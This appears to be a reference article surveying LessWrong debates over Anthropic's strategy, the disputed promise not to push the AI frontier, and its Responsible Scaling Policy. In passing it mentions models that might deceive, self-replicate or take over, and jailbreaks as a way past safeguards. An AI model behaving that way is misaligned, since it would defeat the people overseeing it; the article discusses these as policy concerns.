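# LessWrong debates over Anthropic's strategy and the replies of Anthropic employees

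## Anthropic's case for building advanced models, and the charge that it speeds up the race

LessWrong is an online forum where people discuss human reasoning and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Anthropic is an AI company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021 after a dispute with OpenAI's executives, and said they would put safety first. Since 2023, LessWrong users have argued about whether the company has done so. They have asked whether it speeds up the development it warns about, and whether it broke an understanding that it would not push the frontier (the most capable AI models at a given time). They have also asked whether its published safety policy binds it to anything, and why it asked departing staff not to criticise it. Anthropic employees have replied in many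 of these threads.

The two sides know each other. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic's first funding round because they shared forum members' worries about AI, and well-known people in the same circle encouraged engineers to apply there.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is a company statement, and critics can fairly hold the company to it, but employees' posts and comments on LessWrong are mostly their own opinions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of the technical staff, posted the company's statement on the forum for discussion, but he has labelled one of his own comments "opinions my own". He also once posted a comment for Jack Clark, the head of the policy team, who was ill, and noted that the words were Clark's. Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) is also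 a personal statement, by a philosopher who was leaving a large funder of AI safety work to join the company.

Outsiders' reports of private conversations are weaker evidence than any of these. In March 2023, for instance, a LessWrong user recalled an employee saying, roughly, that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front of the pack so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front. Readers can't check the wording of such a remark, or whether the employee was describing a policy, a habit or a hope. Whether Anthropic ever promised anything of the kind became a separate dispute.

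### The seven premises

The fullest early account of the strategy came from outside the company. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg (2023), in *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, wrote up what she had learned while deciding whether to take a job on Anthropic's operations team. She had read the company's papers and talked to people inside and outside it. Anthropic, she reported, meant to be one of the "top players", with models on a level with those of OpenAI and DeepMind, and its leaders thought that nobody could solve alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend) separately from building advanced AI. She then listed seven premises under which such a strategy would make sense:

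1. Nobody has an obviously better plan for solving alignment that avoids keeping up with the largest current models.
2. Researchers do not understand deep learning, the technique behind these models, and have no theory of it, so experiments on existing models are the best way to learn.
3. There is a high enough chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, will grow out of current deep learning.
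4. There is a high enough chance that behaviour seen in today's models will still matter in much more advanced ones.
5. Progress on alignment, together with a good influence on the field's norms, can more than cancel out the harm of bringing AGI closer.
6. Anthropic can track which of its actions speed up the field, and will give up profit, brilliant recruits or the goodwill of investors when it has to.
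7. If a better idea appears, or the company drifts from its mission, its leaders can change course and stop trying to keep up.

If the third premise is wrong and deep learning turns out to be a dead end, Anthropic's safety research loses most of its value, but faster progress in language models also does much less harm, because it does not bring AGI nearer.

Readers questioned the first premise early. One commenter under the post accepted that hands-on work with real systems was a sensible way to learn about them, but had never seen a list of the behaviours that appear only in the largest models, with reasons why they justified the risk. The same commenter asked why Anthropic needed to talk about competing with OpenAI if its aim was to study large models. The answer in the thread was mainly that the newest models cost more than philanthropists would pay, so the company needed investors and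 revenue, and also that governments listen more to a major developer. The LessWrong user aysja later asked, under an Anthropic strategy essay, why a company slightly behind the frontier could not develop automated testing or methods of control just as well.

The evidence for the sixth and seventh premises was thin. Staff told Dixon-Luinenburg that colleagues took doubts about a release or a publication seriously. When pressed on this in the thread, one commenter conceded that the team had delayed some decisions until it had dealt with staff doubts, but said it was hard to tell whether this had changed the outcomes or only postponed them. Nobody had yet tested whether the company would drop its whole strategy if employees made a good argument against it, and people who take a job at Anthropic tend to accept the strategy already.

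### When faster AI could still be a gain

The dispute over acceleration depends on the fifth premise, which some invented dates can illustrate. Suppose that without Anthropic, AI capable of causing a catastrophe would arrive in January 2036 and a reliable way to make it safe in July 2036, leaving a dangerous gap of six months. Now suppose that Anthropic's work brings the AI forward by six months, to July 2035. If it also brings the safety method forward by twelve months, to July 2035, the gap disappears. If it brings the method forward by only three months, to April 2036, the gap grows to nine months.

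In general, the new interval is the old one plus the months by which AI comes sooner, minus the months by which safety comes sooner. The premise holds if Anthropic speeds up safety by more months than it speeds up AI. Nobody can observe either number, because each compares the actual world with one in which Anthropic does not exist.

Anthropic staff gave Dixon-Luinenburg reasons to think the company speeds up the race only a little. They argued that OpenAI already meant to go as fast as it could, so another competitor would not make it hurry more, and that Anthropic might even draw investors and customers away from OpenAI. She weighed this against less direct effects, since another well-funded company advertises the commercial value of large models and adds to investors' excitement. Carlsmith, while explaining his move to Anthropic, acknowledged that comparing the present with a world that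 simply lacks the company can also mislead. Its safety-minded employees would presumably otherwise be working in governments, non-profits or other AI companies, and what they would have achieved there should be subtracted from what they contribute at Anthropic.

The calculation also assumes that advanced AI systems can be made safe. If they can't, Anthropic's work can't make them safe any sooner, and speeding up AI development only does harm unless Anthropic uses its research to persuade the world to stop in time. Much of the argument in March 2023 was about that possibility.

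### The "Core Views" thread

Anthropic published its own case on 8 March 2023. The company said it existed largely because safety research had to use frontier models, for several reasons. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles. Researchers need to see how safety techniques change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work with large models is likely to prove it.

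The company acknowledged that this created a "difficult trade-off", because safety research might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. As a sign of restraint, it disclosed that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only after the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed.

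The first long objection in the LessWrong thread on Anthropic's statement concerned race dynamics, the pressure on AI developers to move faster because their competitors do. The commenter found the company's outlook coherent and sympathised with its need for money, but wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that expressed the most concern about safety, seemed to be racing each other, increasing excitement and speeding up progress across the field. The commenter guessed that the race felt out of control from inside Anthropic, and wanted the company to make slowing it a top priority.

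Another user thought Anthropic deserved credit for holding Claude back when it could have released it before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An earlier release would probably have brought Anthropic a great deal of investment and attention, and start-ups normally take such chances. The first commenter agreed that the restraint was impressive but doubted that even an admirably run company would be enough.

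A third view was that the restraint might have achieved little. This commenter believed that word of Claude's abilities had reached OpenAI employees, and that ChatGPT may have come about in large part because someone there saw or heard of a demonstration. The commenter put only about 30% on this and named no source, so it is a guess about motive. In reply, someone ranked actions by how much they speed up AI, from least to most: building nothing, building in complete secrecy, building something that competitors hear about, giving public demonstrations, and releasing a product. By that ranking, Anthropic had done less harm than OpenAI, which chose to launch ChatGPT. Someone else added that an act can be very bad even when worse ones were available.

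The delay is probably the best evidence for the sixth premise in this period, because Anthropic made a real sacrifice by waiting. But this kind of restraint is limited, since a company that waits until its competitors have nearly caught up will release sooner whenever they move faster.

In a comment that Hatfield-Dodds posted for him, Clark said the policy team was briefing officials on how quickly AI was improving, pressing for better ways to measure the safety of models, and answering governments' questions. These activities did not amount to a plan for slowing the race. In a separate comment, Hatfield-Dodds said Anthropic aimed to gain hands-on experience with safe AI "without making things worse", and he named race dynamics among the things it should not worsen.

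The most substantial employee reply was about how hard alignment would be. The company's statement had described three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are enough to prevent a catastrophe. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is a real danger, but a large scientific effort can avert it. In pessimistic ones, safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Asked how likely each was, Chris Olah, a co-founder who leads research into the inner workings of models, declined to give an official figure. He thought opinion inside the company averaged out to something near "a uniform prior over possibilities", an even spread, because so little evidence favoured any of them. He added that even a 33% chance of the pessimistic case was "absolutely terrifying", and that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without compelling evidence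 against that case.

Olah also explained why much of the research aimed at the easier cases. He thought a given amount of work might raise the chance of success in those cases from 20% to 30%, a larger gain than the same work would bring in the hardest ones. Simple techniques also gave researchers something to test, and the worst scenarios are dangerous largely because simple techniques appear to work in them and then fail. The immediate goal for those scenarios was to recognise them, by examining models' internal workings and looking for early signs of deception in weaker systems.

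A critic in the same thread replied that the scenarios call for opposite actions. Building bigger models quickly does little harm if safety is easy but is reckless if safety is nearly impossible, and a company that spreads its bets evenly cannot both scale up and stop. The critic also noted that capabilities can appear abruptly as models grow, citing an Anthropic paper in which accuracy at three-digit addition jumped from almost nothing to 80% after a slight increase in model size. If researchers cannot predict such jumps, the critic argued, they should pause and work out exactly how GPT-4 surpassed GPT-3 before training anything larger. On an uncharitable reading, spreading its bets evenly let Anthropic justify scaling against any objection, because it could always appeal to a different scenario.

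Staff accepted part of this. Someone replying from the Anthropic side wrote that even the abrupt changes seen so far had mostly taken place over tenfold increases in computing power. They therefore expected some continuity but would not rule out a sudden jump. Olah's rule about compelling evidence meets the objection in principle, since a company that followed it would stop before building something it could not show to be safe, but the rule does not specify who judges the evidence or when. Anthropic promised in its statement to make public commitments on that point, and published them in September 2023 as the Responsible Scaling Policy.

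aysja later found a further difficulty in the pessimistic case. Anthropic's fallback there was to sound the alarm, but it was hard to see how anyone would learn that advanced AI cannot be controlled except by losing control of it. Another commenter raised a problem of selection. If many groups estimate the difficulty of alignment with some random error, those whose errors happen to be optimistic are the ones who will judge the risk worth taking, and they impose it on everyone.

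Some of the disagreement is about how likely the worst case must be before it should decide Anthropic's strategy. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* (2025) puts at least a 60% chance on alignment being very hard, and says that even a 15% chance of needing a pause of ten to thirty years would make Anthropic's emphasis on racing authoritarian states look "pretty crazy". The post also recalls a conversation in which Hatfield-Dodds agreed with its author about the 15%. If that recollection is right, the two differed less about the odds than about how a company should respond to them.

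In 2026, a commenter returned to the 2023 thread and called the proposal to stop and study how capabilities emerge a sad missed opportunity. The commenter argued that improvements between generations of models had once been easy to describe, such as learning arithmetic, but had since become so diffuse that the research might no longer be possible.

### Remmelt Ellen's charge and Jaan Tallinn's answer

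In September 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who had supported research teams at the training programme AI Safety Camp, argued that Anthropic's founders had been "moderate accelerationists" since their time at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei helped to lead the work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Ellen drew heavily on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. By her account, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand of the most powerful chips then available, when researchers considered a few dozen a large number, and he prevailed over colleagues who preferred to go more gradually. In 2020 Amodei's team published the "scaling laws", which showed how predictably models improve with more data and computing power, and a paper describing GPT-3. Researchers at Google, DeepMind, Meta and several Chinese companies took notice.

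Part of this had already come up on the forum in 2023, when a commenter on Dixon-Luinenburg's post objected to calling the founders OpenAI's former safety leaders, given Amodei's part in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Another commenter looked up Amodei's LinkedIn profile, which showed that he had led the safety team from 2016 to 2018, then became research director and later vice-president of research. Anthropic itself credits members of its founding team with leading the effort to train GPT-3.

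The facts about who built GPT-3 are fairly secure, and the dispute is over what would have happened otherwise. The usual defence is that somebody else would soon have done the same. Ellen replied that Google had invented the underlying technique but declined to invest heavily in it until ChatGPT appeared. He guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought such a product forward by at least a few years, and he saw no safety progress at or before Anthropic that could make up for this. Google's delay does undercut the claim that rapid scaling was inevitable in 2020. But it also suggests that the whole industry changed pace with ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched almost two years after Anthropic's founders had left. Ellen's case is therefore stronger against the founders' work at OpenAI than against Anthropic, and he himself called their later actions less bad. He had set out to write a countercase and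 said that it was not a balanced analysis.

Several people defended the founders' choice on other grounds. One thought that critics greatly overvalued small delays, because if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, the main effect is to leave the field to people who don't worry. Another compared the more than $600 billion that companies were investing in AI each year with the less than $0.2 billion spent on safety, and concluded that one more researcher can do far more to expand safety work than to speed up AI development. That may be true of a typical recruit, but it is harder to believe of the few people who led the work on GPT-3.

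Tallinn, one of the investors Ellen had criticised, replied that people often ask him why he invests in AI if he fears it. He thought they were usually wrong to assume that AI would advance much more slowly without his money. He argued that prominent founders have no trouble finding funds, and that if he had refused, Anthropic would most likely have taken venture capital from the start, perhaps at a better valuation. His policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he thought his donations were more useful if AI advances quickly.

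Tallinn conceded that the criticism was fair from the standpoint of functional decision theory, which asks what would follow if everyone who reasons in the same way made the same choice. A refusal by all such investors might change something even if one investor's refusal would not. He also allowed that backers known for caring about safety may have helped Anthropic with its first hires. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong user, had turned down a chance to invest for different reasons. He wanted to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans and to keep his judgement free of a financial interest. Tallinn had also hesitated over signalling, but he did not think a world in which he had declined to invest was obviously better.

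At least one Anthropic employee replied to Ellen. The employee had joined four years earlier, in 2021, still thought the company was an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well, and promised to quit if it crossed certain lines that the employee had written down in advance. The employee said that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on Anthropic. They said they had no time for a detailed response and that some of their reasons for disagreeing rested on information that was not public. They did not identify specific errors in Ellen's claims about GPT-2 and GPT-3.

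## The claim that Anthropic would not push the frontier

When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it advertised the largest as better than competitors' models. This surprised many LessWrong users, who had understood that Anthropic would build powerful models for research but let other companies sell them first. Other users, some of them just as well connected, had never heard of such a plan.

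People disagreed partly because they used "pushing the frontier" to mean different things. A company can train a frontier model and keep it for its own research, as Anthropic did with the first Claude in 2022. It can also release a model better than any previously available to the public, which moves the public frontier. The size of the advance mattered too, because some people remembered Anthropic promising only that it would not "meaningfully" advance the frontier.

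People also disagreed about how firmly anyone had said this. An intention is what someone plans at the moment, and a policy is a rule an organisation follows until it changes the rule. A commitment also gives other people grounds for complaint if the organisation changes its mind. Suppose the best public model scores 80 on some test and Anthropic releases one that scores 81. That would break a commitment never to sell the best model, but probably not a commitment to avoid meaningful advances. If Anthropic had only an intention, it would owe people at most an explanation.

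### How far Claude 3 moved the frontier

Anthropic announced that Claude 3 set "new industry benchmarks" and that the largest version, Opus, was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". It also stated its hypothesis that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes.

The published scores were less impressive than this language. Anthropic mainly compared Opus with the original GPT-4, which was a year old. In a footnote, it acknowledged that engineers had reported higher scores for the newer GPT-4 Turbo after optimising the prompts. According to figures collected in the LessWrong post that opened the discussion, GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every benchmark for which both had results. These included MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems on which Opus scored 60.1%, and HumanEval, a programming test on which it scored 84.9%. Opus may have set a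 record on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a score of about 50%, but there was no GPQA score for GPT-4 Turbo. Someone in the thread also tried the models on 267 word-grouping puzzles, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3.

One commenter who had written that Claude 3 did not substantially advance the frontier changed their mind after using it instead of GPT-4 for a day's work. It seemed noticeably better at coding and mathematical reasoning than its scores implied, and the commenter conceded that it advanced the frontier "at least a little".

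Anthropic seems to have thought the step was larger. In June 2024, when it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a LessWrong user reported having asked the company whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. According to the user, Anthropic said it had no such policy and believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at release. This is one person's paraphrase of a private answer, but it is consistent with the company's advertising.

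Claude 3 was therefore a frontier model by any reasonable standard, and it probably moved the public frontier a little. It is unclear whether it did so "meaningfully", since nobody had defined the word. Small advances can also add up, as when Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems in one of Anthropic's internal coding tests, up from 38% for Claude 3 Opus. One commenter could imagine Anthropic's leaders sincerely seeing such releases as small compared with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, "especially with a sprinkle of motivated reasoning". Another thought the company should get no credit for keeping to a definition it hadn't explained.

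A critic in the Claude 3 thread argued that Anthropic had misled people whether or not Opus outperformed its competitors. If it did not, the announcement was misleading, and if it did, Anthropic had misled the people it had allowed to expect otherwise. Anthropic partly addressed the first charge, a complaint about marketing, in its footnote. The second charge depends on what the company had led people to expect.

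### Who reported a promise

The best-known account is from Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first investors. He said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had left him with the understanding that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". His statement later disappeared from the internet, but other people had already copied it.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and longtime LessWrong participant, then described a fairly long conversation he had with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Gwern came away believing that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would "only release access to second-best models". It would wait for another company to release something better before catching up, staying competitive without driving the race. He thought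 the first two generations of Claude had fitted this policy, since Claude 2 was still substantially weaker than GPT-4.

The two accounts are easy to confuse. In some copies of a later comment by Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, Gwern's paragraph directly follows a line introducing Moskovitz's statement, so it looks like Moskovitz's own words. But the paragraph begins by referring to "Dustin" in the third person, and the conversation in October 2022 was Gwern's. The difference matters because Claude 3 might be consistent with Moskovitz's version, which leaves room for small advances, but is hard to reconcile with Gwern's, which leaves none. Moskovitz also remembered a commitment, while Gwern wrote of a policy.

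Moskovitz and Gwern are very different people, and both took away much the same message, which is fairly strong evidence that Amodei said something like it. But their accounts are not wholly independent, because Gwern wrote his down about a year and a half after the conversation, and only after Moskovitz had spoken.

Reports of what other employees said are weaker evidence. In late 2025, Mikhail Samin, a LessWrong user critical of the company, published a post that quoted the early 2023 remark about staying near the front of the pack as an employee's own words. A reader pointed out that the words came from Arnold's summary of the conversation from memory. Samin removed the quotation and apologised. Someone else remembered an employee mentioning a gap of 18 or 24 months behind the frontier, but added that the employee later denied it.

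Anthropic's public statements were vaguer than any of these private ones. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Amodei said that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building models "way bigger" than other organisations', and that it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". Those remarks are more about the size of models than about when to release them. A defender of the company thought they were compatible with releasing a model on a par with GPT-4 a year after GPT-4. Hatfield-Dodds had listed "advancing capabilities" among the things Anthropic did not want to make worse, and the company had once written that it did not "wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities".

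One user complained that people on the forum were attacking Anthropic over that last phrase, and had even written a song about it, when a wish is only one consideration among several. The user thought people on LessWrong tended to hear much firmer promises than speakers intended. A critic who had cited Amodei's podcast remarks replied that they were the evidence anyone could quote. The critic said the more typical evidence came from employees who had agreed in private that Anthropic was implying it would stay behind, but did not want to name them. Anthropic's public record supports the claim that it intended not to push the frontier, while the case that it had a policy or made a commitment depends on private conversations.

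### The pitch deck

Critics also quoted a leaked investor pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The deck also described a planned frontier model that would need about 10^25 arithmetic operations to train.

One commenter argued that Amodei must have lied to someone if he told investors that he hoped for an insurmountable lead but told Moskovitz that he would avoid any meaningful lead. Another user replied that start-ups routinely exaggerate to investors. The first commenter thought this went far beyond ordinary exaggeration and was perhaps fraud.

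Gwern saw no contradiction, because a company can be far ahead of nearly everyone without selling its best model. He imagined a market in which Anthropic and one other developer are well ahead of the rest, and a newcomer considers spending $10 billion to overtake them. The two leaders have unreleased improvements, so as soon as the newcomer launches, they can cut prices or bring out the next version. The newcomer ends up third with a product nobody needs. Investors can foresee this, so they never provide the $10 billion. Gwern compared this with Intel and AMD, which for years earned large profits from computer chips while holding back improvements to use against anyone who tried to compete.

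In this scenario, Anthropic could train frontier models and still keep the promise Gwern remembered by letting the other leader release first. Everyone else would still be too far behind to catch up. Someone added that "anyone" in the deck might mean new entrants, such as the French company Mistral, rather than OpenAI.

The critic thought this was a strained reading of a document meant to raise a billion dollars or more, since few investors would want a company that had committed itself never to sell a better product than its main competitor. Someone replied that a start-up had raised tens of billions after telling investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation", evidently alluding to OpenAI. Gwern's argument does show that the deck can't disprove the promise, because the promise was about releasing models and Anthropic's prediction was about training them. But the deck is hard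 to reconcile with any hope that Anthropic would stay out of the race to train the most capable models.

A simpler possibility is that the plan changed. One commenter suggested that Anthropic did intend, until mid-2022, to stay at the frontier without pushing it much further, but dropped the idea in late 2022 or early 2023, perhaps because ChatGPT had set off a race.

### What Anthropic employees replied

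Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's alignment methods for weaknesses, replied in the Claude 3 thread that he had never formed the impression, while considering whether to join, that Anthropic wouldn't advance the state of the art. He described the earlier strategy as a "more amorphous" plan to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety research. The company had since adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), under which it would scale and deploy models only as its safety measures allowed.

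The RSP would permit Anthropic to release the best model in the world if it judged the model safe enough. A critic replied that the policy was equally compatible with staying behind the frontier, and that many readers had understood it as a promise to be careful in addition to the earlier restraint. The critic argued that if Anthropic had used the RSP to replace its earlier position, it should have announced the change. Another commenter concluded that they should have read the RSP more carefully, and said they would probably stop sharing ideas with Anthropic for a while.

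Hubinger gave more detail in the comments on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong post that defended the release of Claude 3 on the grounds that competition would divide investors' money. Several commenters objected that this defense missed the main complaint, which was about honesty. In a forum poll, most respondents did not think the release had increased the risk from AI, but people could hold that view and still believe Anthropic had broken its word.

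Hubinger accepted that there was "a real rumour" of a promise. But he said he had talked regularly with many senior employees before he joined the company, and none of them had mentioned it. Another user replied that a different Anthropic employee had confidently described the idea as widespread in 2022, the year before Hubinger joined. The user sent Hubinger the employee's exact words privately, and Hubinger disputed the user's description of them. He wrote that employees had certainly talked in 2022 about being careful with releases, but that it had always been extremely clear to him that these were "general thoughts about strategy" and not commitments.

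Hubinger's testimony is good evidence that Anthropic didn't promise restraint to everyone, but much weaker evidence about Amodei's conversations with Moskovitz and Gwern, because he wasn't present for them. The claim he rejected in the Claude 3 thread, that Anthropic would "never advance the state of the art", was also stronger than the one Moskovitz reported.

Other employees reportedly conceded a little more to the critics. When Arnold raised Moskovitz's belief with several of them at a social event, some said Anthropic had never made an explicit commitment, though avoiding the frontier might have been among its "de facto strategic priorities" a couple of years earlier. Someone agreed that the mismatch was odd, and the conversation moved on. Arnold later wrote that he regretted not pursuing the matter.

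### Benefiting from an uncorrected impression

Even if Anthropic promised nothing, it may have gained from people believing that it had. The critic in the Claude 3 thread pointed out that engineers who worry about AI are more likely to join a company they think isn't racing, and found it implausible that Anthropic did not know what people believed. A commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call* said staff might have actively spread the misconception, knowingly let it stand, or hardly been aware of it. The commenter thought a company that wants to build AGI and have a reputation for caution should look for such misunderstandings and correct them, even though nobody expects this of ordinary companies.

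Some people put more of the blame on those who had believed the claim. One commenter thought that almost no business with hundreds of employees and billions of dollars of investment could hold back for long in such a competitive field, whatever its leaders had intended. Someone else recalled that the promise had seemed more plausible when Anthropic began, before the boom that followed ChatGPT. Another defender could understand why the company stayed silent, given how harshly people treated what it did publish. The critic answered that a company whose technology might kill everyone owes the public an explanation, whether or not the public is friendly.

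One suggestion would have avoided much of this. A company could announce that it will follow a rule until further notice, and promise only to tell everyone clearly when the rule changes. If Anthropic had done this in 2022, it could still have released Claude 3, but it would have had to tell Moskovitz and prospective employees first.

### Arnold's six explanations and Samin's post

In September 2025, under Remmelt Ellen's post about Anthropic's founders, Arnold published part of a document that he had originally written for Anthropic employees. He listed six ways to explain the gap between what Moskovitz and Gwern believed and what the company did:

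1. They read more into Amodei's words than he meant, and a reasonable bystander would mostly blame them.
2. Amodei communicated badly, in a way that was understandable but was bound to confuse people.
3. He meant it and later changed his mind, in which case denying that there was a commitment is closer to lying.
4. He chose vague words to reassure an important backer without committing himself.
5. He lied to both of them.
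6. He was deceiving or confusing himself.

Arnold did not claim to know which explanation was true. He argued that even honest but careless communication was serious from someone raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology, and that most of the other explanations also gave people reason to be slower to trust Amodei's reassurances. He aimed this especially at employees. They had told him they found Amodei's answers to hard questions at internal meetings compelling, but Moskovitz had presumably felt reassured too.

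There is little evidence for choosing between the six explanations. Gwern and Moskovitz have similar memories, which is some evidence against the idea that the listeners were mainly to blame. The employees' comments about past priorities are consistent with a change of mind or poor communication. No public evidence shows what Amodei intended in those conversations, so the harsher explanations remain conjectures.

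Samin's post, published on 28 November 2025, named a third person, Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had bought $500 million of Anthropic shares. Samin wrote that Singh had come away with the same impression as Moskovitz. He also wrote that Anthropic's leaders had made the promise to many people, including prospective employees and philanthropic investors, and that some of them now felt Amodei had betrayed it. He argued that if circumstances had changed the policy, Anthropic should say so openly. He kept most of his sources confidential, so readers can't check the new claims. He said he wasn't sure whether Gwern had understood Amodei to be making a commitment.

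Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, objected that Samin mixed evidence with inference. Ngo wanted more discussion of whether Anthropic's leaders had deceived people or had changed their minds, as leaders sometimes must. Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee speaking for himself, wrote that he had non-public information that pointed in "very different directions" and that he knew several of the people cited had lied about Anthropic before. In some cases he accepted a fact but strongly disagreed with how Samin had framed it. He did not say in that comment whether the promise about the frontier was one of those cases.

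Another commenter thought it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier, and that employees would have made the world worse by resisting. But they also believed that the company's leaders had been either dishonest about whether they would push it or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour.

Small benchmark differences matter less to the argument than they did when Claude 3 came out. Samin wrote that new Anthropic releases now routinely pushed the frontier, and even the commenter who welcomed this assumed it was true. The remaining dispute is over what Amodei told people around 2022, and the main evidence is still the memories of those he spoke to.

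## What the Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to

When LessWrong users accused Anthropic of breaking its word about the frontier, some employees answered that its real commitments were in the RSP, which was public. Critics doubted that a company could bind itself with a document it could rewrite, and Anthropic had revised the RSP eight times by July 2026.

### From test to pause

The 2023 policy was built on if-then commitments: if a model reached a given capability, Anthropic would have the corresponding safeguards in place before going further. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 covered more dangerous models, such as one that could help someone make biological weapons, and required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anthropic left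 the higher levels for later but promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

Staff had to test a model for dangerous capabilities each time its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. They also aimed for a sixfold buffer between the model they tested and the danger threshold. With this buffer, if a model passed its tests at 100 units of effective compute, the dangerous capability should not appear before about 600 units. Staff would test again at 400, so the next test should come before the model reached the threshold. If a model reached the threshold, Anthropic had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards. If it could not, it had promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

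Anthropic could also revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones.

With version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead had to make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards under the 2023 policy, but under version 2.0 it only prompted more testing.

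### Hubinger's "pauses done right"

Evan Hubinger, who helped draft the policy, made the best-known argument for it in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He thought anyone calling for a pause must have a condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to have that condition written into RSPs. He also argued that governments could not do much with a demand to pause that included no such condition, and that companies would agree more readily to restrictions on future models than to giving up money they were already making.

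In the good outcome Hubinger described as possible, companies would first promise to stop scaling when tests found certain capabilities. He thought such tests could be reliable, because researchers can train a model to do its best at a task and see how well it does. But nobody yet knew how to test reliably whether a model would choose to do harm, so he thought RSPs should leave an explicit gap for models that might be able to take over. Governments would then turn the voluntary policies into law, which Hubinger thought they were good at when, say, 80% of companies had accepted a standard and the other 20% were going ahead without it. Eventually the law would fill the gap by requiring developers to show that they understood a model's inner workings, and those that could not would stay paused.

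So the long pause in Hubinger's story depends on a law that applies to every company. One commenter feared that policymakers would think too highly of RSPs, which were still vague about the most dangerous models. Another warned that companies might decide, when it mattered most, that their policies did not require a pause. Hubinger agreed that this was "a serious concern" and wanted more public scrutiny because of it. The second commenter also suggested that each company write two policies, one to follow on its own and a stricter one to follow if others agreed to do the same. Hubinger, who noted that he was not a lawyer, thought competition law currently made this impossible. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy took an approach similar to the commenter's two-policy proposal.

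In early 2025 a forum reviewer judged that the post had mostly held up, but that its title was wrong about voluntary RSPs and roughly right only about RSPs that governments enforce. Hubinger replied that he had included regulation as a step in his story. The reviewer accepted this but still objected to the title and no longer saw a likely way to get 80% of companies to adopt reasonable policies in time.

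### Why Greenblatt did not expect a pause

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought the RSP had probably encouraged other companies to write similar policies, and that most of those were worse. But he found Anthropic's descriptions of it misleading, because they led people to believe the company would stop until its safeguards were good enough. He gave several reasons not to expect this:

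- Anthropic could change the policy to require less, so any pause would last only until it did.
- It had not yet written the requirements for ASL-4, the level at which he thought AI might threaten humanity's survival, so nobody could assume they would be sufficient.
- The ASL-3 requirements were vague, and no independent body had to confirm that the remaining risk was low.

Greenblatt also expected that if Anthropic soon built AI able to replace all human intellectual work, it would fail to show that the system was reasonably safe and would carry on anyway. He tentatively thought this might be the better choice, if Anthropic was more responsible than its competitors. He complained that employees and the public did not know to expect it. He suggested that leaders tell staff how likely they would be to abandon the RSP if competing required it.

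One possible defence was that Anthropic could not say such things without hurting its business and helping less careful companies. Greenblatt thought this was a fair point, but that it did not justify misleading people deciding where to work.

### The May 2025 change

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The only insiders the standard had previously excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all "sophisticated insiders", defined as those who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights.

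Anthropic argued that these people added little to the risks ASL-3 was meant to address. It said that for amateurs to make weapons with Claude, many users would need an unguarded model, which they were more likely to get through a jailbreak (prompting that gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft. Greenblatt replied that a stolen model could spread widely, and that the same standard also had to protect models able to do a junior researcher's job, which competitors would have good reason to want. He also could not tell how many employees the exception covered.

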